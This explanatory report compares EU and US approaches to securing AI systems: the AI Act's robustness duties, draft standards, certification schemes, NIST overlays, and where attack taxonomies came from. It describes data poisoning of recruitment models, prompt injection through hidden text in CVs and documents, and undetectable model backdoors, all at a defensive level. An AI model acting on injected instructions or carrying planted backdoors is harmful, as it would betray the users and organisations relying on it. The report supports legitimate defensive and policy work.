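| Control | Measures in a draft European standard | Adapted federal controls, in outline |
| Test | Poisoning tests in the same draft | Threat modelling and vulnerability analysis, in outline |
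| Certificate | No EU cybersecurity scheme for AI | Authorisation of the cloud service, not the model |

### The requirement in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*. High-risk systems include those used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I).

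Paragraph 5 names data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. National authorities can fine a provider that breaks its duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

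The paragraph does not mention prompt injection, although an instruction hidden in a CV would be an obvious way to attack recruitment software that uses a language model. Prompt injection may still count as evasion, which the act describes as inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake". That wording fits the BSI's broad use of "evasion" better than NIST's narrower one.

Paragraph 5 covers only attacks by "unauthorised third parties". If an honest clerk recorded the wrong hires by mistake, paragraph 4, which covers errors and faults, would apply instead. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both kinds of disturbance. The bribed clerk is a harder case, because the client had authorised the clerk to enter records, though not false ones.

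None of these duties applies to the recruitment company yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first deadline.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III purposes, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

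The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late, as the Council of the European Union (2026) acknowledged in the text it agreed in May. In the meantime, the GDPR still requires the company to secure applicants' personal data. The AI Act's separate cybersecurity duty for the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) has applied since August 2025.

### From requirement to control and test

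"Appropriate" measures are hard to plan for, so the EU relies on *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't.

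EN 18282 will be the standard for AI cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) is the draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Under the draft, a provider first identifies its vulnerabilities and threats and decides which risks are relevant. It then chooses measures, tests them against acceptance criteria and documents the results. The clause on data poisoning has five headings, taken from the verbs in Article 15. The examples below are illustrative and don't come from the draft.

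| Heading | What the recruitment company might do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Have a second person at the client confirm each hire |
| Detect | Look for a college whose graduates suddenly start to succeed |
| Respond | Stop retraining while it investigates |
| Resolve | Delete the false records and go back to an earlier model |
| Control | Leave the final choice of applicants to a person |

A separate clause covers testing for resistance to poisoning. The company could add 200 invented hiring records to a copy of its training data, retrain the model and see whether the rankings change. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in its technical documentation. This flexibility is useful because defences against poisoning are immature, but two providers could both follow the standard and still protect their systems quite differently.

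The CEN and CENELEC draft also defines data poisoning more broadly than Article 15, which mentions only the training data set. The draft's definition includes data that a system uses or retrieves while running, so the false bank details in the wholesaler's supplier files would count. A provider that relied on NIST's label for that attack, indirect prompt injection, might therefore look for its duties in the wrong clause. The draft defines both kinds of prompt injection, but its clause on threats to generative AI lacks the poisoning clause's five subdivisions.

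The draft came out on 15 May 2026 and was open for comment until 15 July, according to the catalogue page of DIN, the German standards institute (*Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already decided, as an exceptional measure, that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if the comment stage went well. If a standard skips the vote, they will deal with the comments in the next version, so a weakness found in the poisoning test in June might remain in the first edition. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft, whereas the six threat lists are free.

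ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a finished European standard, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

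In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the baseline uses both for poisoning:

| Stage | Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing threats | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Include data poisoning in the analysis |
| Preparing data | Check and clean data, and repeat this when revising the model after user feedback | None specific to poisoning |
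| Using public data | Record where the data came from and how the developer obtained it | Record the web address and the date |
| Testing | Test every model before release | Use independent testers |
| Monitoring | Keep logs | Search the logs for signs of poisoning |

A company could therefore meet every requirement without mentioning poisoning in its threat analysis, although an assessor would probably ask why. The rule on public data is more concrete. ETSI explains that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". If someone reports that a website served malicious text in March, a developer with dated records can check whether it copied the site then. The records can't prevent the attack, but without them the developer might have to discard the whole dataset.

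ETSI has also published an AI threat ontology, which defines terms and the relationships between them, such as which threat agent exploits which weakness in which asset. ETSI uses it to explain what makes a threat specific to AI. The ontology can help standards writers use the term "poisoning" consistently, but it contains no requirements for a company to comply with.

### Who can issue a certificate

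Under the AI Act, a provider of recruitment software checks its own system, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, without needing an outside assessor. Outside assessors are involved mainly in some biometric systems and in products, such as medical devices, that already need an independent assessment.

Article 42 offers a voluntary alternative for cybersecurity. If a high-risk system has a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme, authorities presume that it meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers. For example, a certificate for a server's encryption would not show that the provider had checked its hiring records. The Commission must also have published the scheme's reference in the Official Journal.

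EU cybersecurity certification schemes are made under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The Commission asks ENISA to prepare a scheme, ENISA drafts it with experts and national authorities, and the Commission adopts it. Accredited companies or national authorities, not ENISA, issue the certificates at one of three levels of assurance: basic, substantial or high. At the basic level, a scheme may let a company assess itself and issue a statement of conformity.

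The first scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and covers products such as smart cards. ENISA published a draft scheme for cloud services in 2020, but governments argued for years over whether it should require protection from foreign laws. The Commission has not adopted a scheme designed for AI systems, so the recruitment company can't yet use Article 42 to show that it has dealt with poisoning. A high-risk system can also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, and the provider shows this in its declaration of conformity.

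In January 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act that would normally give ENISA twelve months to prepare a certification scheme. Schemes could cover an organisation's overall security as well as its products and services. The proposal would also allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers. The 2019 act applies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a replacement. Faster drafting would help with AI, but a deadline for ENISA wouldn't have settled the dispute over the cloud scheme, because that dispute was political.

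### What the German and French schemes check

Companies can already use national instruments in Germany and France. Germany's BSI published its AI cloud criteria catalogue, AIC4, in 2021. France's ANSSI runs SecNumCloud for cloud providers and PASSI for security auditors, and its guide to generative AI refers to both.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who decides | What it could show about the hiring records |
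|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | A cloud service that uses machine learning | An independent auditor, using the BSI's criteria | Whether the provider assessed and tested the risk of poisoning |
| SecNumCloud | A cloud provider | ANSSI | Whether the host protects stored records from intruders |
| PASSI | A company that carries out security audits | ANSSI | Whether the people who inspect the system are competent |

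AIC4 comes closest to certifying the AI itself. Besides security and robustness, its criteria cover data quality, performance, reliability, explainability and bias. The auditor issues a report rather than a pass mark. One type of report assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and the other also assesses whether they worked over a period of months. The second type is much more useful against poisoning, because someone could start corrupting the training data long after a single inspection.

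AIC4 builds on C5, the BSI's catalogue for ordinary cloud services. C5 began as voluntary guidance, but German law now requires a C5 report for cloud services that process patient data in the public health system. No comparable law requires an AIC4 report.

A SecNumCloud qualification would not stop the bribed clerk, who has a valid password and enters the false records through the normal form. It does address foreign access to data, since ANSSI requires qualified providers to be protected from non-European laws. A PASSI auditor could find the weakness in the form, but PASSI qualifies the auditor, not the software. An advertised "PASSI audit" shows only that a qualified company examined the supplier's system, so a customer should also ask what the auditor found.

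### The American route

No general US federal law requires companies to protect AI systems from poisoning, but federal agencies must secure their own systems with controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through *overlays*, which select the controls that matter for a particular kind of system and explain how to apply them.

NIST (2026) published an outline of the first overlay, for predictive AI, in January. One of its two worked cases is software that scans CVs and learns from the results of interviews and hires. NIST matches each control to attack numbers from its taxonomy. These four of its eleven worked-out controls are relevant to poisoning:

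| Control | What NIST adds for predictive AI | Attack numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-06) | Let each account reach only the datasets it needs | NISTAML.011, .013 |
| Vulnerability scanning (RA-05) | Scan at deployment and after significant changes to the model | NISTAML.024, .026 |
| Threat modelling (SA-11(02)) | Keep track of threats to the model, data and tools | NISTAML.013, .022, .05, .051 |
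| System monitoring (SI-04(02)) | Detect attempts at poisoning and evasion automatically | NISTAML.031 |

In the last row, NIST's explanation of monitoring mentions poisoning but cites only the number for model extraction. An agency that searched the outline for the poisoning number, NISTAML.013, would miss a control meant for that attack.

Least privilege would stop the clerk from changing another client's records, but not from adding false records to their own employer's. NIST also proposes a control that accepts data only from trusted sources, though it has not yet given details. That wouldn't help, because the employer trusts the clerk. Threat modelling is more likely to help, since someone would have to ask who gains if the model favours a particular college.

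NIST planned to publish a full draft by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In early December, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the latest text. NIST had renamed the project in October, after a presidential order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The overlays are optional, and NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they need.

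NIST's Cyber AI Profile, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is broader and less detailed. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The preliminary draft gave each security outcome one of three priority levels.

After NIST received more than 1,400 comments, its *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed dropping the priorities because a hospital and a shop may need different ones and any set could quickly become outdated. Both reasons are sound, but the change would make the profile harder to turn into a duty. Instead of requiring a supplier to achieve every high-priority outcome, a buyer would have to draw up its own list. NIST's renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" in November 2026.

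The nearest American equivalent to a certificate comes from FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. Assessors check a service against controls from SP 800-53. In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising AI services such as chatbots through 20x, a faster process that relies more on automated evidence and was still in pilot at the start of 2026. If a federal agency wanted to use the recruitment software as a cloud service, the company would generally need FedRAMP authorisation. Like SecNumCloud, FedRAMP mainly covers how the provider runs and protects the service, not whether the model learned from genuine hires.

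### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST SP 800-171 explains how to protect sensitive but unclassified government information. NIST can't fine a company for ignoring it, but the Pentagon requires many of its contractors to follow it. In 2021 one of these contractors, MORSECORP, reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had misled the government about its cybersecurity.

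The same could happen with AI guidance. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to put it into its contract rules. The framework must cover data poisoning, among other risks. A wider change is under way for ordinary cybersecurity. Federal purchasing rules will require certain contractors to meet federal cybersecurity standards by the end of 2030, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

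European governments use their buying power in the same way. French ministries, for example, must generally use SecNumCloud or an equivalent when they put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud. The legal duties differ for companies that have only private customers. An American company that sells recruitment software to such customers could ignore NIST unless one of them objected, but from December 2027 a company that sells the same software in the EU will have to comply with Article 15 whoever its customers are.

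### Can anyone certify protection against open-ended attacks?

Some security specialists doubt that a certificate for an AI system can mean much, because attackers can invent methods that no tester has tried. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues support this doubt by warning that most mitigations rest on experiments rather than mathematical proof. Like ENISA, they also warn that defences can make a model perform worse.

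In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody could find by querying the model in a reasonable time. A laboratory that has only tested a model this way therefore cannot justify certifying it as free of backdoors.

Random testing can be falsely reassuring here. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 randomly chosen CVs through the recruitment software and finds no suspicious result. If the software mishandled one CV in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But if only a handful of real applicants attended the college, the sample may contain none of them, and the software could still give the college's graduates an unfair advantage every time they applied.

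Retraining creates a further problem, because a test of October's model is weak evidence about November's. Under the AI Act, changes that a provider planned and documented at its first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. Monthly retraining could qualify as such a change, and the clerk's false records could then enter the model while the original declaration of conformity remained valid. ETSI recommends a new round of security tests after every major update, but a small monthly change may not count as major.

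Supporters of certification can reply that a certificate doesn't have to guarantee that attacks will fail. An auditor can establish whether a second person confirms each hire, whether the company can restore an earlier model, and whether its testers tried adding false records. Each question has a definite answer, and a buyer would want to know before purchase if any answer was "no". Article 15 requires appropriate measures rather than immunity from attack. CEN and CENELEC likewise state that their measures don't guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

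The reply is convincing for process, hosting and testing, but not for claims that a model is secure. Sales material can easily confuse the two, so a useful certificate would name the model version, the date, the attacks tried and what the testers assumed an attacker could know or change. It would also lapse, or require new tests, when the company retrained the model on new records.

Independent assessment matters too, as the gap between MORSECORP's two scores shows. Assessing one's own defences against poisoning is likely to be harder than completing MORSECORP's checklist, because fewer of the questions have an agreed answer. Yet the AI Act lets the recruitment company assess itself, and ETSI only recommends independent testers. A client that wants more assurance can require an outside audit in its contract, including a test with false hiring records.

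## What Europe borrowed and what it added

The draft European standard for AI cybersecurity, the BSI's guide and NIST's taxonomy all use the terms "evasion" and "poisoning". A sceptic could conclude that European agencies mostly translate American work and add some references to EU law. That argument has four premises:

- The names of the attacks are American.
- The European texts came later.
- The European texts rely on American sources.
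- The European texts add no category of their own.

Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of copying, because two agencies that read the same research will use the same terms anyway. An acknowledgement or a long passage with nearly the same wording is better evidence.

### Who named the attacks

American universities did much of the earliest work. In 2004 researchers at the University of Washington studied how spammers adapt their messages to a filter, and in 2008 a group at Berkeley showed how to corrupt a filter's training data. According to *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, a report by the Israeli security company Adversa AI, members of the Berkeley group later published the field's first detailed taxonomy. They sorted attacks by whether the attacker influences training, which security property the attack breaks, and whether it has a particular target. NIST's dimensions of stage and goal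 closely resemble this scheme.

European researchers joined this research early. In 2012 Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, in Italy, published a study of poisoning with Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov, both then in Tübingen, Germany. Nelson had earlier led the Berkeley study of spam filters. A year later Biggio and colleagues published *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. They calculated how changes to a malicious PDF file would affect a detector's score, then altered the file until the detector accepted it.

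Vassilev and colleagues cite all these studies except the Berkeley taxonomy's own scheme by name, and their reference list includes at least twelve works that Biggio wrote or co-wrote. Early papers on other attacks also came from both continents:

| Attack | Early research | Where most of the researchers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2008; 2012 | Berkeley; Cagliari and Tübingen |
| Evasion | 2004; 2013 | Seattle; Italy and Germany |
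| Property inference | 2015 | Rome |
| Backdoor | 2017 | New York |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2023 | Saarbrücken, Germany |

The United States produced a larger share of the research than this table suggests. Of the nearly 2,000 papers Adversa AI collected from about ten years of research, 47% came from the United States, 13.5% from China, and 5.3% each from Britain and Germany. Adversa AI thinks China's true share is considerably higher, because language differences hid some of its research. About 23% of the papers had authors from more than one country.

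The premise about names is half right because the terms came from an international research field in which Americans were the largest group. NIST also adopted them from that field, and Vassilev and colleagues describe their terminology as consistent with the research literature.

### Which texts came first

NIST published a draft taxonomy in October 2019, with several authors from MITRE. A year later MITRE and Microsoft released a threat matrix, which MITRE developed into ATLAS. The European firms Bosch and Airbus were among the companies that contributed to the original matrix.

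| Date | Publisher | Text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | NIST | Draft taxonomy |
| October 2020 | MITRE, Microsoft and partners | Threat matrix |
| December 2020 | ENISA | Report with 74 threats |
| April 2022 | CNIL | Taxonomy with three families of attack |
| May 2023 | BSI | First guide to large language models |
| August 2023 | OWASP | First finished list for language models |
| January 2024 | NIST | First final edition of its taxonomy |
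| April 2024 | ANSSI | Guide to generative AI |

ENISA's report came out about two months after the threat matrix, which left little time to base a classification on it. NIST's draft had been public for fourteen months, so ENISA could have drawn on it for its list of attacks. But the eight categories ENISA sorts threats into come from the general taxonomy of computer threats it published in 2016.

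ANSSI took its three families of attack from the CNIL, which had published them 21 months before NIST's first final edition. Publication dates are misleading here too, because ANSSI's guide appeared less than four months after that edition and might seem to adapt NIST's scheme.

American organisations were the first to publish a draft, which was available by late 2020. But ENISA and the CNIL both published their classifications before NIST finished its own, so the American work came first only if drafts count.

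### Who cites whom

Citations are a more direct test. The table below sorts references by the publisher's origin, for ANSSI's 2024 guide and the joint risk analysis it published in February 2025. Each entry is counted once.

| Origin of the reference | ANSSI's guide | Joint risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 22 | 3 |
| EU bodies and laws | 2 | 3 |
| Other European countries | 1 | 2 |
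| Britain and the United States jointly | 1 | 1 |
| NIST, CISA, MITRE and OWASP | 7 | 4 |
| Asian agencies and international bodies | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 33 | 22 |

Seven of the 33 references in ANSSI's guide (21%) come from the US. Five concern ordinary software security, including tools that check source code for flaws. The other two, both from NIST, are the AI Risk Management Framework and a taxonomy of attacks. ANSSI lists them as further reading on subjects the guide doesn't cover, alongside works from ENISA, the BSI and the CNIL.

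In its guide's chapter on attacks, ANSSI credits the CNIL instead. It also cites the 2023 paper from Saarbrücken on indirect prompt injection, which NIST's taxonomy cites too. ANSSI's staff clearly knew that taxonomy, and it may have influenced them in ways the references don't show, but they did not base the guide's classification on it.

The joint analysis leans more on American lists. Under AI vulnerabilities, ANSSI and its partners recommend NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange. They include none of ENISA's reports, although 13 of the 19 countries behind the text belong to the European Union. The omission is probably due to the age of ENISA's main reports. The United States had also kept its lists up to date, which made them more useful in 2025.

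Borrowing in the other direction is less common. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists more than 400 references, but none to ENISA, the BSI or ANSSI. It does cite a report on defences from the European standards body ETSI and British government work on machine learning security. One reason for the gap is that NIST built its taxonomy mainly on research papers. The three agencies' guides can be useful to organisations such as hospitals, but they contain little original research for NIST to cite.

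The premise about sources therefore holds for software security and recommended reading, but not for the part of ANSSI's guide that classifies attacks.

### The origin of ANSSI's three families

The CNIL's 2022 dossier describes ATLAS as a collection of attack methods. The families called manipulation, infection and exfiltration appear in Adversa AI's report, which the CNIL dates to April 2021, but not in ATLAS.

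The two sets of definitions match almost sentence by sentence. Adversa AI describes infection attacks as a way to worsen an AI system's decisions and secretly control the system. The CNIL makes the same two points in French, in the same order. Both then list contaminated training data, hidden triggers and malicious models.

| Family | What both definitions include | What the CNIL adds |
|---|---|---|
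| Manipulation | Evasion, and making a model do a task its owner didn't intend | Denial of service |
| Infection | Poisoning, backdoors and malicious models | Nothing of substance |
| Exfiltration | Theft of training data and of a model's internal details | An explicit link to confidentiality and privacy |

The CNIL cites Adversa AI's report a few pages earlier, for a chart of the applications that attackers target most, but it gives no source for the three definitions. The CNIL had the report and used nearly the same words, so direct borrowing is much more likely than both texts drawing on an older one.

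ANSSI's most distinctive categories therefore probably came from an Israeli company through a French regulator, the CNIL, which translated them and arranged the attacks by when they happen. Its additions made the families more useful to the agencies that adopted them, because a security agency needs a category for denial of service and a data protection authority has to explain why a stolen model concerns it.

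Listing three families side by side can also suggest that they are similarly important. In Adversa AI's collection of papers, manipulation accounted for 82.6% of the research on attacks, infection for 9.5% and exfiltration for 7.8%. These figures measure what researchers studied, and a company could still face more data thefts than manipulated images.

ANSSI has since moved away from the CNIL's names. In the joint analysis, ANSSI and its partners call the three categories evasion, poisoning and extraction, probably because those terms were more familiar to foreign agencies. But they define evasion as altering input data, so a flood of ordinary questions that overloads a chatbot no longer clearly fits any of the categories.

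### A French checklist in an international text

The CNIL contributed to that change. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), the French version of the joint analysis, lists the CNIL among five French institutions that worked on it. The others include Inria, the national computer science institute, and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency.

The names of the families disappeared, but much of the CNIL's practical advice stayed. The checklist in the joint analysis has eight groups of measures, and five have headings from the CNIL's 2022 dossier:

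| CNIL, 2022 | ANSSI and partners, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Avoir un plan de déploiement | Have a deployment plan |
| Être vigilant aux ressources utilisées | Be vigilant about the resources used |
| Sécuriser et durcir le processus d'apprentissage | Secure and harden the learning process |
| Fiabiliser l'application | Make the application reliable |
| Penser une stratégie organisationnelle | Thinking an organisational strategy |

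The wording of the headings is better evidence of borrowing than their order. "Thinking an organisational strategy" is odd English but a word-for-word translation of the French, and the first four measures under that heading match the CNIL's. All five headings also appear in the same order as the CNIL's, though anyone following the course of a project might choose a similar order.

Through this text, 19 agencies in 18 other countries supported a French regulator's checklist. Twelve of the countries are in the European Union, and the others are Norway, Britain, Canada, India, Singapore and South Korea.

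No American agency signed the analysis that ANSSI presented at the Paris summit. This is weak evidence of a disagreement about AI security, since the signatories recommend three American lists. The United States also declined to sign the summit's political declaration, so the reason may have had little to do with the analysis.

### Texts that both sides wrote

Several important texts are both European and American. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and America's CISA published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* together in November 2023, with more than 20 organisations taking part. ANSSI and the BSI both signed the guidelines. ANSSI and its partners state that they built their 2025 analysis, which has a largely French checklist, on these guidelines.

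NIST's taxonomy has become less purely American too. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute wrote the 2025 edition with Vassilev and four others. The six state that they contributed equally, and they thank many of Davies's institute colleagues for helping to update the text.

The OWASP AI Exchange is an even clearer case. OWASP is an American foundation, but Rob van der Veer, who started the Exchange, is Dutch and works for a software company in Amsterdam. He has also worked on the European security standard for the AI Act. When European agencies recommend the Exchange, they are therefore partly recommending European work.

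In August 2025 the BSI and ANSSI published a joint paper that adapts *zero trust* to systems built on language models. Zero trust means that a system checks every request for access, even one from inside the organisation's network. NIST codified the approach in 2020, after an analyst at the American company Forrester had popularised the term in 2010. Security managers in the Jericho Forum, a group that began in Britain, had promoted a similar idea since 2004.

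The BSI and ANSSI set out six design principles:

- authentication and authorisation
- restrictions on input and output
- sandboxing, which means running a program in a closed environment
- monitoring and control
- threat intelligence, which means following what attackers do
- awareness among users and developers

Suppose an employee's AI assistant asks the company's mail program to send a contract to an unknown address. An ordinary program might send it because the request comes from the employee's assistant. Under zero trust, the program would check whether the employee is allowed to send that contract to that address. It could also ask for confirmation, since hidden text in a document may have prompted the request.

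NIST's version of zero trust concentrates on users, devices and programs that request access to something. The BSI and ANSSI extend it by treating a model's output as untrustworthy even when the user and the assistant are both genuine. OWASP's 2025 list had already advised developers, in one sentence, to treat the model like any other user and take a zero-trust approach. The Franco-German paper is mainly a fuller account of that advice.

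### Seven possible European additions

The remaining premise is that European agencies have added no category of their own. Seven ideas are plausible counterexamples, though some are controls or ways of organising advice rather than threats. An idea counts as *shared* if an American publisher had it first, *renamed* if only the term differs, *extended* if the European version goes further, and *new* if it has no close American predecessor. American texts on general security count as predecessors because European agencies could have borrowed from those too.

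| Candidate | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threats without an attacker | Shared | General American guidance already covered accidents |
| A fallback without AI | Shared | Planning for failed systems is older than AI |
| Traceability | Renamed | American texts call most of it accountability |
| ENISA's sector layer | Renamed | It does the job of a NIST profile |
| Trusted hosting | Extended | France adds protection from foreign law |
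| Rights as the thing protected | Extended | EU law makes the protection enforceable |
| Legal threats | New | No American list had such a category |

ENISA was the first of the six publishers to apply a scheme that includes threats without an attacker to AI, but the idea was not European. NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment had already sorted the sources of threats into adversarial, accidental, structural (which covers equipment failure) and environmental. These four types cover nearly everything in seven of ENISA's eight categories. ENISA's list was still more useful to a hospital in 2020, because NIST's draft taxonomy and MITRE's matrix did not cover a tired doctor who mislabels photographs.

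In October 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, with "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback" as one of its five principles. ANSSI recommended a fallback without AI 18 months later. The White House wanted to help people whom an automated system had failed, such as someone wrongly refused a benefit, while ANSSI wants to keep the organisation itself working. Companies on both continents had contingency plans for computer failures long before either text. ANSSI added the request that every AI project have a fallback, including for cases where the system still runs but gives inconsistent answers. The joint analysis kept this advice in its checklist.

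**Traceability.** A NIST guide from 2001 already listed accountability as a security objective alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. The best argument for calling traceability a European addition is that ANSSI includes *explicability* in it. ANSSI follows the CNIL in defining explicability as the ability to identify the criteria a system used to reach a result, which a record of who asked what doesn't provide.

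ANSSI added explicability to the definition, but its own recommendation on record-keeping doesn't provide it. An investigator could use the records to find the document that misled a chatbot, but not to learn why the model relied on that document over another. The recommendation remains close to what NIST calls accountability.

ENISA's 2023 framework of good practice has one layer for ordinary cybersecurity, a second for AI, and a third for the needs of a sector such as health, energy, telecommunications or the car industry. A hospital that uses AI to classify skin moles would secure its servers, then protect its labelled photographs, then follow the rules for medical devices.

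NIST has used *profiles* since 2014 to adapt general guidance to a particular setting, and its AI Risk Management Framework, which came out five months before ENISA's framework, includes them. ENISA went further by supplying examples for several sectors, whereas NIST's first profile under the AI framework, in 2024, dealt with generative AI in general. A hospital would learn more from a worked example than from an invitation to write its own profile. But the underlying idea is the same, and the agencies differed in how much they had finished.

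**Trusted hosting.** The United States began government approval of cloud services before France did, with the FedRAMP programme in 2011. France also requires approved providers to be protected from non-European laws. ANSSI recommends such a provider if the data is sensitive, the system is critical to the organisation, or its users are not trusted. ANSSI also treats a model as being as sensitive as its training data, so a ministry that trained a model on confidential files would need to protect the model as carefully as the files.

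The Pentagon arguably has a similar concern, since it generally requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States. But keeping data in Europe doesn't fully solve the European problem, because an American company that stores a ministry's model in Paris may still have to obey an American court. French approval is meant to address that risk, and it applies well beyond defence.

NIST's Privacy Framework, which covers harm to individuals, came out eleven months before ENISA's report. European protection of individuals' rights goes further because the GDPR obliges organisations to consider such harm when they choose security measures. The threat lists from ENISA and ANSSI hardly use the idea, so this addition comes from EU law and the CNIL's risk method.

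ENISA has a separate category for legal threats, which covers court action and breaches of contract. These have no obvious place in NIST's four types of threat source, and neither NIST's 2019 draft nor MITRE's matrix had a category for them. The category is arguably not a real addition, because ENISA took it from its general taxonomy of 2016 and nothing about it is specific to AI. OWASP also now covers part of it by including unclear licences and changed terms of use under supply chain.

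Still, legal threats can do the same damage as attacks. If a court ordered the hospital to stop using its patients' photographs, the hospital might have to withdraw its classifier, just as it would if an intruder had corrupted the photographs. A security team could not prevent the order, but it could record which photographs went into which model and keep an older version ready. ENISA's category gives the team a reason to do so. Europe therefore did add to the categories it borrowed, although its clearest addition is a general category that ENISA applied to AI.
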